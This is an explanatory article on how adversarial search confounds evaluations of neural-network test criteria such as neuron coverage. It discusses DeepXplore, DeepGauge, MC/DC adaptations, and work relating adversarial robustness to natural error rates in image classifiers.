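# Adversary-oriented search as a confound in testing neural networks and evaluating their test criteria

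## Background: test criteria, adversarial examples and natural errors

A test criterion for a neural network is a rule that scores how thoroughly a set of inputs exercises the network. Software engineers began to propose such rules in 2017, by analogy with the coverage measures they use for ordinary programs. The best known is neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose activation exceeds a set threshold on at least one test input. Researchers hope that inputs with a high score will expose more of the network's mistakes than inputs with a low one. To check this, they need examples of mistakes, which they have mostly produced by altering inputs until the network gets them wrong. This is a form of adversary-oriented search, which is any procedure that produces or chooses test inputs by steering towards errors. Such a search can find many errors whether or not the criterion is any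 good, which makes the usual evidence for test criteria hard to interpret.

### Classifiers, neurons and test suites

Most of the experiments use image classifiers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) defines classification as assigning each input to one category from a fixed list. MNIST, a popular dataset, contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. An MNIST classifier takes the brightness of each pixel and outputs ten numbers that sum to 1, one per digit. Its answer is the digit with the largest number. CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes) are used for the same kind of task. A misclassification is a wrong answer on a single input.

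Between the pixels and the answer lie layers of neurons, which are small computing units. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights, adds them up with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, write this as

$$N(X) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i \, N_i(X) + b\Big)$$

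where the $N_i$ are the neurons of the previous layer, $w_i$ the weights, $b$ the constant and $\sigma$ the function. A common choice of $\sigma$ returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights and constants from data, so there is no hand-written logic for a tester to read.

A test suite is a set of inputs for testing a model. Developers usually make one by setting aside part of their data, and they report accuracy, the share of these inputs that the model classifies correctly. In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) objected that accuracy depends heavily on how representative the test data are and leaves the inside of the network unexamined. Test data are also expensive because people have to label them, and an affordable suite will miss many rare situations.

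### Coverage in ordinary programs

Testers of ordinary programs have long measured how much of the code their tests run. Statement coverage is the share of a program's instructions that the tests execute, and branch coverage is the share of its branches, such as the two sides of each "if", that they take. Coverage matters because tests cannot reveal a bug in a line they never run. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) give the example of a program that misbehaves only when its input equals one particular eight-digit hexadecimal value. Random tests will almost never produce that value, but a coverage report would show the untested branch. Some standards make coverage compulsory. Ma and colleagues cite ECSS-E-ST-40C, which requires 100% statement coverage for software at two critical levels.

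Running a faulty line does not always reveal the fault, though, and the value of coverage is disputed even for ordinary programs. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which code coverage did not correlate with defect detection. Neural network testers borrowed the idea of coverage from ordinary software testing, where the support for it is weaker than its place in the standards suggests.

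Code coverage is no use for testing a neural network, because the network does the same arithmetic on nearly every input. Pei and colleagues found that for most of the systems they tested, a single randomly picked input reached 100% code coverage while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons. The activations differ between inputs, so they proposed counting those instead.

### Neuron coverage

Let $N$ be the set of neurons, $T$ the test suite, $\text{out}(n, x)$ the activation of neuron $n$ on input $x$, and $t$ a threshold that the tester chooses. Neuron coverage is

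$$\text{NC}(T, t) = \frac{|\{\, n \in N : \text{out}(n, x) > t \ \text{for at least one } x \in T \,\}|}{|N|}$$

(Pei and colleagues print "for all $x$" in their formula, and Harel-Canada and colleagues copy it, but the accompanying definition makes clear that one input is enough.)

Harel-Canada and colleagues give an example of a network with six neurons, five in a hidden layer and one at the output. They first rescale the activations within each layer to lie between 0 and 1. For the example input, four of the six neurons exceed a threshold of 0, so coverage is 4/6 = 0.67. With the same network and input, only one neuron exceeds a threshold of 0.75, so coverage falls to 1/6 = 0.17.

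Adding inputs to a suite can never lower its coverage. If a second input raised a fifth neuron's activation above 0, the score at that threshold would rise to 5/6, and no later input could reduce it. Larger suites therefore tend to score higher simply because they contain more inputs.

### Finer criteria

Neuron coverage treats each neuron as either on or off. Ma and colleagues wanted a finer measure, so they first recorded the lowest and highest activation each neuron reaches over the training data.

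DeepGauge's $k$-multisection neuron coverage divides the range of each neuron's outputs on the training data into $k$ equal sections. If $N$ is the set of neurons, the score is the share of all $k \times |N|$ sections into which the neuron's output falls for at least one test input.

Neuron boundary coverage is the share of corner regions that a test suite reaches. Each neuron has two corner regions, one below its training minimum and one above its training maximum, so there are $2 \times |N|$ in total. Strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper regions and divides by $|N|$.

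Top-k neuron coverage, which needs no threshold, is the share of neurons that rank among the $k$ most active in their layer for at least one input.

*Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) introduced surprise coverage, which is based on how far each input lies from the training data. In one version, an input's surprise is the distance from its activations to those of the nearest training input in the predicted class, divided by the distance from that training input to its nearest neighbour in any other class. Kim and colleagues divide the range of surprise, up to a chosen maximum, into equal buckets, and the score is the share of buckets that the test suite fills. They set a maximum because an input can be arbitrarily surprising but irrelevant, such as a traffic sign shown to a classifier of animals.

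Usman and colleagues computed several of these scores for the standard test sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10. These sets consist of natural inputs, which arise in ordinary use or data collection and which nobody has altered to make the model fail. LeNet-1 and LeNet-5 are small digit classifiers, and ResNet20 is a deeper network for photographs.

| Criterion (%) | LeNet-1 | LeNet-5 | ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|---|
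| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 100.0 | 96.1 | 100.0 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | 31.0 | 74.0 | 99.2 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 23.8 | 67.1 | 14.0 |
| k-multisection, k = 10 | 95.0 | 90.7 | 98.8 |
| k-multisection, k = 1,000 | 60.2 | 59.1 | 71.2 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.9 | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 0.9 | 1.2 | 6.5 |

ResNet20's coverage drops from 99% to 14% between one threshold and the next, so a coverage figure is nearly meaningless without its threshold. Results also differ widely between studies. Ma and colleagues report 43.3% boundary coverage for a LeNet-1 on the MNIST test set, while Usman and colleagues report 0.9% on the same test set. The difference is probably due to different trained weights and measuring code, but it is so large that scores can be compared only within one experiment.

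A simpler explanation for the low boundary scores in the table is that test images resemble training images, so they rarely push a neuron's activation outside the range seen in training. Inputs built to be unusual can raise this score more.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that the model gets it wrong while the right answer stays the same. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) includes a well-known example in which a network labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the addition of a pattern so faint that it has to be magnified in the figure, the network labels the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

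Such patterns come from optimisation. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $y$ its right label and $\theta$ the network's weights. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the right label. The change $\delta$ must stay within an allowed set $S$; typically no pixel may change by more than some small $\varepsilon$. Projected gradient descent, the standard method, solves this in small steps:

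$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the loss. The attack moves each pixel a distance $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi$ then brings any pixel that has moved too far back within the limit, and the cycle repeats. The method is called descent because it descends on the negative of the loss. The starting point has little effect on the final loss. Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses for each image clustered tightly.

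The attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) instead looks for the smallest change that makes the network output a wrong label chosen by the attacker. It minimises $\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x + \delta)$, where the first term is the size of the change, $c$ is a weight, and $f$ is zero or below exactly when the network outputs that label.

Neither objective contains a term for coverage. Both find errors because finding errors is what they optimise.

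### Natural errors

Models also fail on natural inputs that nobody has tampered with. Pei and colleagues describe a Tesla on autopilot that crashed into a trailer because the system failed to recognise a high, white vehicle against a bright sky. The company's test set had contained nothing like that scene. Vassilev and colleagues leave failures outside adversarial use, "such as inaccuracy", out of their taxonomy of attacks because they treat them as a separate kind of flaw.

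How often natural errors occur depends on what the model meets. The operational distribution is the distribution of inputs that reach the model in use. Write $C(x)$ for the model's answer and $C^*(x)$ for the right one. The natural failure rate is then the probability of a wrong answer on an input drawn from the operational distribution $D$:

$$p = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\,C(x) \neq C^*(x)\,\big]$$

The attack success rate is the share of attempts by a given attack, at a given budget, that make the model fail. It can differ greatly from the error rate on a test set. Carlini and Wagner trained an MNIST classifier to a test error rate of 0.5%, and their attack succeeded against it in every attempt. The test error rate is an average over a sample of images, while the attack success rate depends on the worst point that a search can find near each image.

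Adversarial examples and natural errors overlap to some extent. Carlini and Wagner observe that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, their easiest kind of attack needs no change at all on the other 20% of inputs. Nor does an input's appearance always show which kind of error it is. In one failure that Pei and colleagues generated, a driving network steered towards the guardrail after they had merely darkened the road scene. Dusk might have produced the same picture, but this one came from a search, and counting such pictures does not show how often dusk would produce them. In some applications, such as phishing detection, the operational distribution itself includes attacks, while for a post office digit reader it mostly does not. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages where researchers looked through 4,600 samples that the system had marked as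 uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples, most of them made by simple cropping, masking or blurring.

### A criterion as a score and as a target

People use test criteria in two ways, which Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) call a "dual purpose" in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a survey of 89 papers.

A tester can use a criterion to score a finished test suite by running the inputs, computing their coverage, and treating the result as a sign of whether the testing was thorough. The same score can help the tester choose which inputs from a large unlabelled pool are worth paying someone to label.

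A test criterion can also be a target that guides a generator of test inputs. In the loop that Guo and colleagues describe, the generator mutates seed inputs and uses coverage as feedback to pick promising seeds and directions of mutation. It stops when coverage reaches a set level or the computing budget runs out. This approach assumes that higher coverage makes errors more likely to turn up.

DeepXplore, the generator that Pei and colleagues built, shows how easily the target gets mixed up with something else. It takes several networks trained for the same task and a seed input that they all put in the same class $c$. It then alters the input to maximise

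$$\sum_{i \neq j} F_i(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

where $F_i(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $i$ gives to class $c$, and $f_n(x)$ is the activation of a neuron $n$ that no earlier input has activated. The last term raises coverage. The others push network $j$ away from the shared answer while holding the rest to it, which is a search for errors. DeepXplore adds an altered input to its suite only once the networks disagree about it. The suite that results has high coverage and is full of errors, and the suite alone gives no way of telling which part of the formula deserves the credit for the errors.

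### The confound

Fires that draw more fire engines also do more damage, because large fires bring out more engines and destroy more. Someone who saw only the number of engines and the amount of damage might conclude that fire engines cause damage. The size of the fire is a confound, a factor that affects both the quantity under study and the outcome, so that they seem linked when neither causes the other. To learn what effect the engines have, one would have to compare fires of the same size.

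Studies of test criteria examine how coverage relates to the number of errors found. Adversary-oriented search can affect both, because it looks for errors directly and its alterations can also push neurons into states that ordinary inputs rarely reach. Li, Ma, Xu and Cao argued in 2019 that such search accounts for the errors others had credited to coverage. Kim and colleagues had complained a year earlier that evaluations focused on the correlation between criteria and adversarial examples at the expense of actual testing. A survey of the field, *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), still listed the relationship between adversarial examples, natural errors and surprise as future work.

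The practical question is whether a suite that scores higher on a test criterion catches more of the natural inputs that a model gets wrong when the search for errors is the same for all the suites compared. A second question is what kind of experiment could show this.

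## How errors found by search are credited to coverage

The first studies of test criteria treated errors as the sign of a good test, and they got most of those errors from a search designed to find them. DeepXplore is the clearest case because its formula includes both the search for errors and the coverage target.

### Coverage and disagreement in one objective

DeepXplore alters the seed image a little at each step, following the gradient to maximise its formula. Two of the three terms push one randomly chosen network away from the answer the others share. The coverage term, with weight $\lambda_2$, raises the activation of a neuron that is still inactive. When the networks disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, so DeepXplore can record an error without a person labelling the image.

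According to Pei and colleagues, a larger $\lambda_2$ covers more neurons and a smaller one produces more disagreements. They set $\lambda_2$ to 0.1 in their main experiments on images. From 2,000 randomly chosen seeds, DeepXplore found 1,996 disagreements for ResNet-50, a large ImageNet classifier, and 827 for the digit classifier LeNet-5.

DeepXplore's error counts don't separate the effect of the disagreement term from that of the coverage term, because DeepXplore saves only images that the networks disagree about. Its suite therefore contains as many errors as inputs. Since adding inputs never lowers coverage, errors and coverage would rise together even if $\lambda_2$, the weight on the coverage term, were zero.

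The disagreement terms seem to have produced most of the errors that DeepXplore found. DeepXplore needed only 35 seeds to activate every neuron in the ImageNet networks outside the fully connected layers, whose neurons are very hard to activate. For the digit networks it needed nine. If coverage rose as quickly in the 2,000-seed runs, the coverage term had few neurons left to activate for the great majority of seeds, yet almost every seed for ResNet-50 still led to a disagreement. When Pei and colleagues tested the coverage term on MNIST, DeepXplore found 10 to 14% fewer disagreements with the term switched on ($\lambda_2 = 1$) than with it off ($\lambda_2 = 0$).

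They acknowledged that high coverage alone "may not induce many erroneous behaviors". They wanted the coverage term for variety, because a search for disagreements alone can find the same underlying mistake repeatedly.

Two other comparisons in their paper are weaker evidence for coverage than they seem. With equal numbers of inputs, DeepXplore covered on average 34.4% more neurons than random test images and 33.2% more than adversarial examples. But only DeepXplore had coverage in its objective, so this mostly confirms that the optimisation works. They also retrained three digit classifiers with 100 extra images, and accuracy improved by 1 to 3% more with images from DeepXplore than with random or adversarial ones. This comparison can't show whether coverage caused the gain, because the DeepXplore images also differed from the adversarial ones in coming from a search for disagreement between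 networks and in changing only the brightness of the picture.

### Adversarial examples as the yardstick

Ma and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, checking whether adversarial examples changed the scores of finished criteria. For each of three digit classifiers, they measured the coverage of the 10,000 MNIST test images. They then made 10,000 adversarial images with each of four attacks, merged each set with the test images, and measured the coverage of each combined set of 20,000. They did the same for two ImageNet classifiers with 5,000 images and three of the attacks.

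The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step along the gradient of the loss, and the basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps. The saliency map attack (JSMA) raises the probability of a chosen wrong class and tends to alter few pixels. The fourth attack is Carlini and Wagner's (CW). The values below are for neuron boundary coverage, the share of regions outside the training range that a test suite reaches.

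| Boundary coverage (%) | Test images only | With FGSM | With BIM | With JSMA | With CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4 | 9.1 | 12.2 | 13.9 | 16.2 | 10.5 |
| LeNet-5 | 8.6 | 10.5 | 11.6 | 13.4 | 9.1 |
| VGG-19 | 2.8 | 8.7 | 7.4 | – | 2.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.1 | 6.9 | 11.5 | – | 4.7 |

Most of the other scores rose too. Ma and colleagues reasoned that because adversarial images can reveal defects and also raise coverage, raising coverage could to some extent improve the detection of defects. This inference is backwards, because the experiment suggests that images that fool the network tend to reach new regions, whereas a tester needs evidence that images that reach new regions tend to fool the network. Getting that evidence would have required images that reached new regions without being attacks.

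The suites also doubled in size, which would have raised the scores anyway, and there was no suite of 20,000 natural images for comparison. The effect of size is clear in another DeepGauge criterion, top-k neuron patterns, which counts the distinct combinations of most active neurons across the layers. With $k = 3$, the 10,000 test images gave 9,301 patterns on LeNet-4, and adding 10,000 FGSM images brought the total to 18,515. Each natural image gave 0.93 patterns on average and each adversarial image added 0.92 new ones, so on this criterion the adversarial images added about as many patterns as one would expect from their number alone.

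Boundary coverage responds to attacks in ways that the size of the test suite can't easily explain, but it doesn't follow the number of errors. Each attack contributed the same number of images, yet on VGG-19, FGSM tripled the score and CW barely changed it, although Ma and colleagues describe CW as arguably the most effective of the four. They suggest that CW makes smaller changes, which may disturb the network's internal behaviour less. If so, boundary coverage was measuring how strongly an attack disturbs the neurons, and a suite full of errors can score almost the same as one with few.

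They judged neuron coverage by the same standard and rated it poorly. At thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75, its scores for the original and adversarial data were almost the same, which they took as a failure to detect defects. Telling attacked images from ordinary ones is useful in an attack detector, but it is different from predicting where a network will go wrong on images that nobody has attacked. However, they cautioned that higher coverage need not uncover new defects in either networks or ordinary programs.

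Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, adapted MC/DC, a stricter kind of code coverage used in avionics. If a program acts when "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4" holds, an MC/DC tester has to show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself. In the version for networks, the conditions and outcomes are neurons in adjacent layers. Two inputs cover a pair of neurons if, between those inputs, the first neuron switches on or off, no other neuron in its layer does, and the second neuron switches too. The score is the share of pairs covered. Three variants replace one or both of the switches with a large change in activation.

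To cover a pair, the program takes an image from the dataset and looks for the nearest second image that meets the condition. It finds this image with linear programming, an exact method for optimising under linear constraints. For large networks, it instead uses a gradient search that starts from an FGSM attack. Sun and colleagues define a bug as an adversarial example. On ten digit classifiers, coverage by the on-off rule was 87% to 100%, and 6% to 19% of the test pairs were adversarial. They judged the criteria useful because a significant portion of the tests were adversarial examples.

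This case is less clear-cut than DeepXplore because nothing in the linear programme rewards a wrong answer. Still, each second image lies as near as possible to an image from the dataset, which is where attacks look for adversarial examples, and Sun and colleagues say they minimised the distance to find good ones. The study lacks a comparison set of equally small changes made without regard to neuron pairs. Such changes might produce 6 to 19% adversarial examples by themselves, or almost none. Only in the second case could the adversarial examples be credited to the criterion.

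They also interpreted the share of adversarial examples in two ways. They counted a significant share as support for the criterion, and they counted high coverage with a low share as a sign that the network was robust. Hardly any result could therefore have counted against the criterion.

According to *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021), researchers had validated the leading coverage criteria largely on inputs from adversarial methods, which are often unrealistic. Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2026) question the validity of the experiments behind Neural Coverage, a newer criterion published in 2023.

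### The assumptions behind coverage

Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) make the objection in general terms in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. According to the abstract, their "preliminary exploration" found that adversarial examples are spread throughout the finely divided space that coverage criteria define, while the available natural samples are very sparse in it. They therefore argue that the fault detection others had credited to high coverage is more likely due to "the adversary-oriented search".

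A few months later, the same four researchers and two colleagues explained the reasoning in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao et al., 2019). They asked why structural coverage works for ordinary programs. A coverage criterion sorts the possible inputs into groups, or cells, and gives credit for the first test that lands in each. In a program, a cell might be all the inputs that take a certain branch. For k-multisection coverage, a cell is all the inputs that put a certain neuron's activation in a certain section of its range, so each input lies in one cell for every neuron. The researchers attribute the value of coverage to two properties of the cells.

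One is homogeneity, which means that either all the inputs in a cell cause an error or none of them do. If $p_z$ is the share of inputs in cell $z$ on which the program fails, then every $p_z$ is 0 or 1. A single test shows which is true of the cell, so a second test there is unnecessary. The program that fails on one particular hexadecimal value is an example, since the branch for that value contains no other input.

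The other is diversity. Covering more cells takes the tests into parts of the program where rare errors may occur. There is some evidence for a version of this in networks. Pei and colleagues compared pairs of digit images on LeNet-5, where an image activated about 84 of the 268 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared an average of 74 active neurons, and two images of different digits shared 46. Activations therefore reflect what is in the picture, and a suite that activates more neurons probably has more varied content, but this doesn't show that varied content exposes more errors.

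Adversarial examples undermine both properties. They lie close to almost any image an attacker starts from, as Carlini and Wagner found when their attack on a digit classifier succeeded every time. A cell that contains an ordinary, correctly classified image is therefore likely to contain adversarial ones too, so passing a test in that cell doesn't guarantee that the network is correct on the rest of it. A search also doesn't have to visit new cells to find errors, because there are plenty in the cells it has already covered. It will report many errors wherever it starts, and if it starts in many places, coverage will be high as well.

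Natural errors have the opposite problem, as they are too rare to appear in most cells. A rough calculation for LeNet-5 shows this. Its 268 neurons, with 1,000 sections each, give 268,000 cells. The network in DeepXplore's experiments had a test accuracy of 98.96%, so it misclassified about 104 of the 10,000 test images. Each image lies in 268 cells, so the misclassified ones reach at most 27,900 cells, about a tenth of the total, and the rest contain no natural error from the test set. Criteria that count combinations of neurons divide the inputs far more finely. There are $2^{268}$, or about $5 \times 10^{80}$, ways for 268 neurons to be on or off, and even if most of them are impossible, 10,000 test images will leave nearly all the others empty. A generator can fill some of the empty cells with altered images and raise its score without getting any closer to the natural errors.

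*Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner, 2022) summarizes Li and colleagues as arguing that coverage criteria may be too coarse for adversarial inputs and too fine for misclassified natural ones. It also reports them as saying that coverage gave no advantage over conventional attacks such as FGSM for generating adversarial examples, and that the coverage of a natural test set did not correlate with the number of its images that the network misclassified.

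Another difficulty, which Li and colleagues point out in the longer paper, is that structural coverage in effect treats all cells as equally probable, although natural inputs are unevenly distributed among them. Covering a cell that no user's input will ever enter raises a suite's coverage as much as covering one that thousands enter every day.

### An invented example with 200 cells

In a made-up example, a criterion divides the inputs into 200 cells, and an attack succeeds on 95% of the seeds from any cell. For simplicity, an altered image stays in the same cell as its seed. Generator A attacks 200 seeds from 40 cells, generator B attacks 200 seeds from 160 cells, and generator C attacks 400 seeds from 180 cells.

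| Generator | Seeds attacked | Cells covered | Coverage | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 40 | 20% | 190 |
| B | 200 | 160 | 80% | 190 |
| C | 400 | 180 | 90% | 380 |

The number of errors is 0.95 times the number of seeds, regardless of coverage. B covers four times as many cells as A but finds no more errors. But someone who compared only A and C would see coverage and errors rise together and might well conclude that coverage finds errors. If a dozen more generators were included and those with high coverage also attacked more seeds, the correlation would just look more convincing.

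Now drop the attack and test on natural inputs, with a failure rate of 1 in 50 in every cell. One input from each of 160 cells reveals about three errors, and 98% of the covered cells show nothing wrong, although every one of them contains inputs on which the model fails. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error in a given cell, a tester needs $n$ inputs there such that

$$1 - 0.98^n \geq 0.95$$

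which gives $n = 149$. Coverage gives credit for the first of these and none for the other 148. Doing this for all 200 cells would take almost 30,000 labelled inputs, and the coverage score would be the same as with 200.

The example is unfavorable to coverage because it spreads the failures evenly across cells. Suppose instead that the natural errors are concentrated in 10 of the 200 cells, where 2 inputs in 5 fail, and that the errors in each of these cells share a cause, or fault, distinct from those in the other cells. The overall error rate is still 1 in 50. One tester spreads 200 natural inputs evenly over 40 cells chosen at random, and another spreads 200 over 160 cells. Both expect four errors, but on average the first will uncover about 1.8 of the ten faults and the second about 3.7. Wider coverage therefore helps find more faults in this case, but counting only misclassifications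 would not show the benefit.

That is close to what Pei and colleagues wanted from their coverage term. It is also why *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* calls simple counts of mispredictions highly misleading and estimates faults by clustering the mispredictions instead. Whether real networks are more like the first version of the example or the second is an empirical question.

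### What four pages could not establish

Li and colleagues published their argument as a four-page paper in the New Ideas and Emerging Results track of ICSE, a large software engineering conference. It is a strong criticism of how others had reasoned. If every suite in a study comes from a search for errors, the errors are no evidence for coverage, regardless of how coverage performs in better experiments.

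The conclusion that the errors are "more likely due to" the search is much weaker as evidence that coverage is useless. It is a judgement about which of two explanations is better, and it leaves open how much each contributed. Measuring that requires running the same generator with and without coverage guidance while keeping its search for errors unchanged.

The lack of correlation on natural inputs is also hard to interpret, because accurate networks make few mistakes. A random suite of 200 MNIST images contains about two that LeNet-5 gets wrong. By chance, roughly one such suite in eight will contain none and one in sixteen will contain five or more. This much noise could easily hide a modest effect of coverage, so a missing correlation would mean little unless the study used many suites or a less accurate network. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial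 Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) disputes the finding outright, using a different kind of coverage.

Whether adversarial examples are everywhere depends on the network and on how much the attacker may change the input. Mądry and colleagues were already training networks to resist attacks in 2017. If attacks on such a network succeeded on 95% of seeds in some cells and 10% in others, the search's starting point would matter a good deal, and coverage might help even an attacker.

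## Choosing which failure to measure: attacks or natural errors

A cleaner evaluation than those in the previous section starts with a choice of which kind of failure the criterion should help find. How easily an attacker can make a model fail is a different property from how often the model fails in ordinary use, and a criterion could help find one kind of failure without helping to find the other.

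### Two quantities for one model

Both properties depend on the model's error set $E$, which contains every input that the model gets wrong. Write $d(x, E)$ for the distance from an input $x$ to the nearest member of $E$. The share of inputs with an error within distance $\varepsilon$, and the natural failure rate, are then

$$A(\varepsilon) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\,d(x, E) \leq \varepsilon\,\big] \qquad\qquad p = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\,x \in E\,\big]$$

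where $D$ is the operational distribution. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, define adversarial robustness as the share of inputs with no error that close, which is $1 - A(\varepsilon)$. An input that the model already gets wrong is at distance zero from an error, so $p$ can never exceed $A(\varepsilon)$.

$A(\varepsilon)$ matters for defence because it is the share of inputs on which the model will fail if an attacker can change any input by up to $\varepsilon$ and is good at finding errors. The success rate of a real attack gives only a lower limit on $A(\varepsilon)$, because a search can miss errors. Ford and colleagues point out that computing the exact distance to the nearest error is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Of hundreds of defence papers, they knew of only one, by Mądry and colleagues,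 whose robustness figures a third party had confirmed.

The natural failure rate matters for planning ordinary use. A post office whose reader misclassifies 0.5% of digits should expect about 5,000 wrong digits in every million, and can estimate the cost of correcting them. $A(\varepsilon)$ doesn't help with that estimate, because hardly anyone tampers with the digits on an envelope. A bank that reads cheques from customers' photographs needs both numbers, because it serves mostly honest customers and a few dishonest ones.

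The definition includes the limit $\varepsilon$ for convenience, and real attackers may not respect it. Someone who can submit any image can reuse an ordinary photograph that has fooled the model before. Natural errors are therefore a security problem too, but $A(\varepsilon)$ for a small $\varepsilon$ does not measure the size of that problem.

### Rare errors that lie close to almost everything

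Carlini and Wagner's accurate but easily fooled digit classifier shows how far the two can diverge. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) reports a more extreme gap in an artificial task simple enough to analyse. The inputs were points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network had to tell which sphere a point was on.

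After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million fresh ones, so its natural failure rate was below about 1.5 in 10 million with 95% confidence. Yet the researchers found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points by running a gradient search along the surface of the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The distance to the nearest error varied little from point to point, so for an $\varepsilon$ somewhat above 0.18, $A(\varepsilon)$ was close to 1 while $p$ was practically 0.

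The search stayed on the sphere that the data came from, so the random sample could have included any of these errors. It included none because they occupy so little of the surface.

On a high-dimensional sphere, a tiny region can be close to nearly every point, because almost all the surface lies near the equator, whichever point is chosen as the pole. A cap around the pole that holds 1% of the surface must therefore extend nearly to the equator, where most other points are. Gilmer and colleagues proved that, for a given error rate on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is greatest when the errors form a single cap. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% limits that distance to about 0.10. Cutting the error rate to one in 10 million raises the limit only to about 0.23.

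The theorem applies to this dataset, whose points are spread evenly over spheres, and photographs are not distributed that way. It also guarantees nearby errors only for a model that makes some errors. A simpler network, better suited to the task, learned a perfect boundary with the same training procedure, so an attack had no errors to find.

### The distance to an error under random noise

For real images, Ford and colleagues studied the problem using random noise. They started with an image $x_0$ that the model classifies correctly and added independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of its $n$ pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. They assumed that the noise leaves the right answer unchanged and that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat.

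Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can then cause an error. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels the image has. The noisy image is wrong when this number exceeds the distance $d$ to the boundary, so the error rate in noise is

$$\mu = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

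where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33, so the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23.

The typical length of the noise is $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, which does grow with the number of pixels:

| Input | Values, $n$ | Typical noise length | Distance to nearest error |
|---|---|---|---|
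| Three numbers | 3 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 5.5 | 0.23 |
| 224 × 224 colour image | 150,528 | 38.8 | 0.23 |

For the largest image, the nearest error is about 170 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is. If an attacker spread the change of 0.23 evenly over all the pixel values, each would move by less than a fifth of one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale. Nearly all the length of random noise lies in directions that make no difference to the result, so an attacker who moves only in the direction that does can cause an error with a much smaller change.

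The boundary of a neural network is not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the flat-boundary formula worked for real models. For images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they found the noise level at which a model was wrong 1% of the time, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent. They did this for ordinarily trained models, models trained on noisy images, and a CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples. Most results were close to the formula's predictions. The adversarially trained model deviated most, with errors further from the images than predicted.

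The formula can be inaccurate for a single image. When noise with $\sigma = 0.08$ was added to one photograph of a panda, the network labelled it "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time, so the formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at a chosen wrong class found an error at 0.189, and an attack that accepted any wrong class found one at 0.024.

### What the general bound covers

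Ford and colleagues also give a result that needs no assumption about the shape of the boundary. It comes from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how compactly one can arrange a region that holds a given share of a Gaussian distribution. Let $\mu$ again be the model's error rate on noisy copies of $x_0$, and let $\varepsilon^*$ be the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error. If $\mu$ is below one half, then

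$$\varepsilon^* \leq -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

and the two sides are equal when the error set is everything on one side of a flat boundary. If $\mu$ is one half or more, the median distance is zero. This holds for every possible model.

The theorem concerns distances from the noisy copies and puts no limit on the distance from the clean image to an error. Suppose a model is correct on every image within a distance of 38.96 of a 224 by 224 original and wrong on everything beyond. With $\sigma = 0.1$, about 1% of noisy copies fall outside that ball, and a typical copy is only about 0.16 from an error, as the theorem requires. The clean original, though, is almost 39 from the nearest error. For clean images, the figure of 0.23 depends on the boundary being roughly flat, which is an observation about the networks that Ford and colleagues tested.

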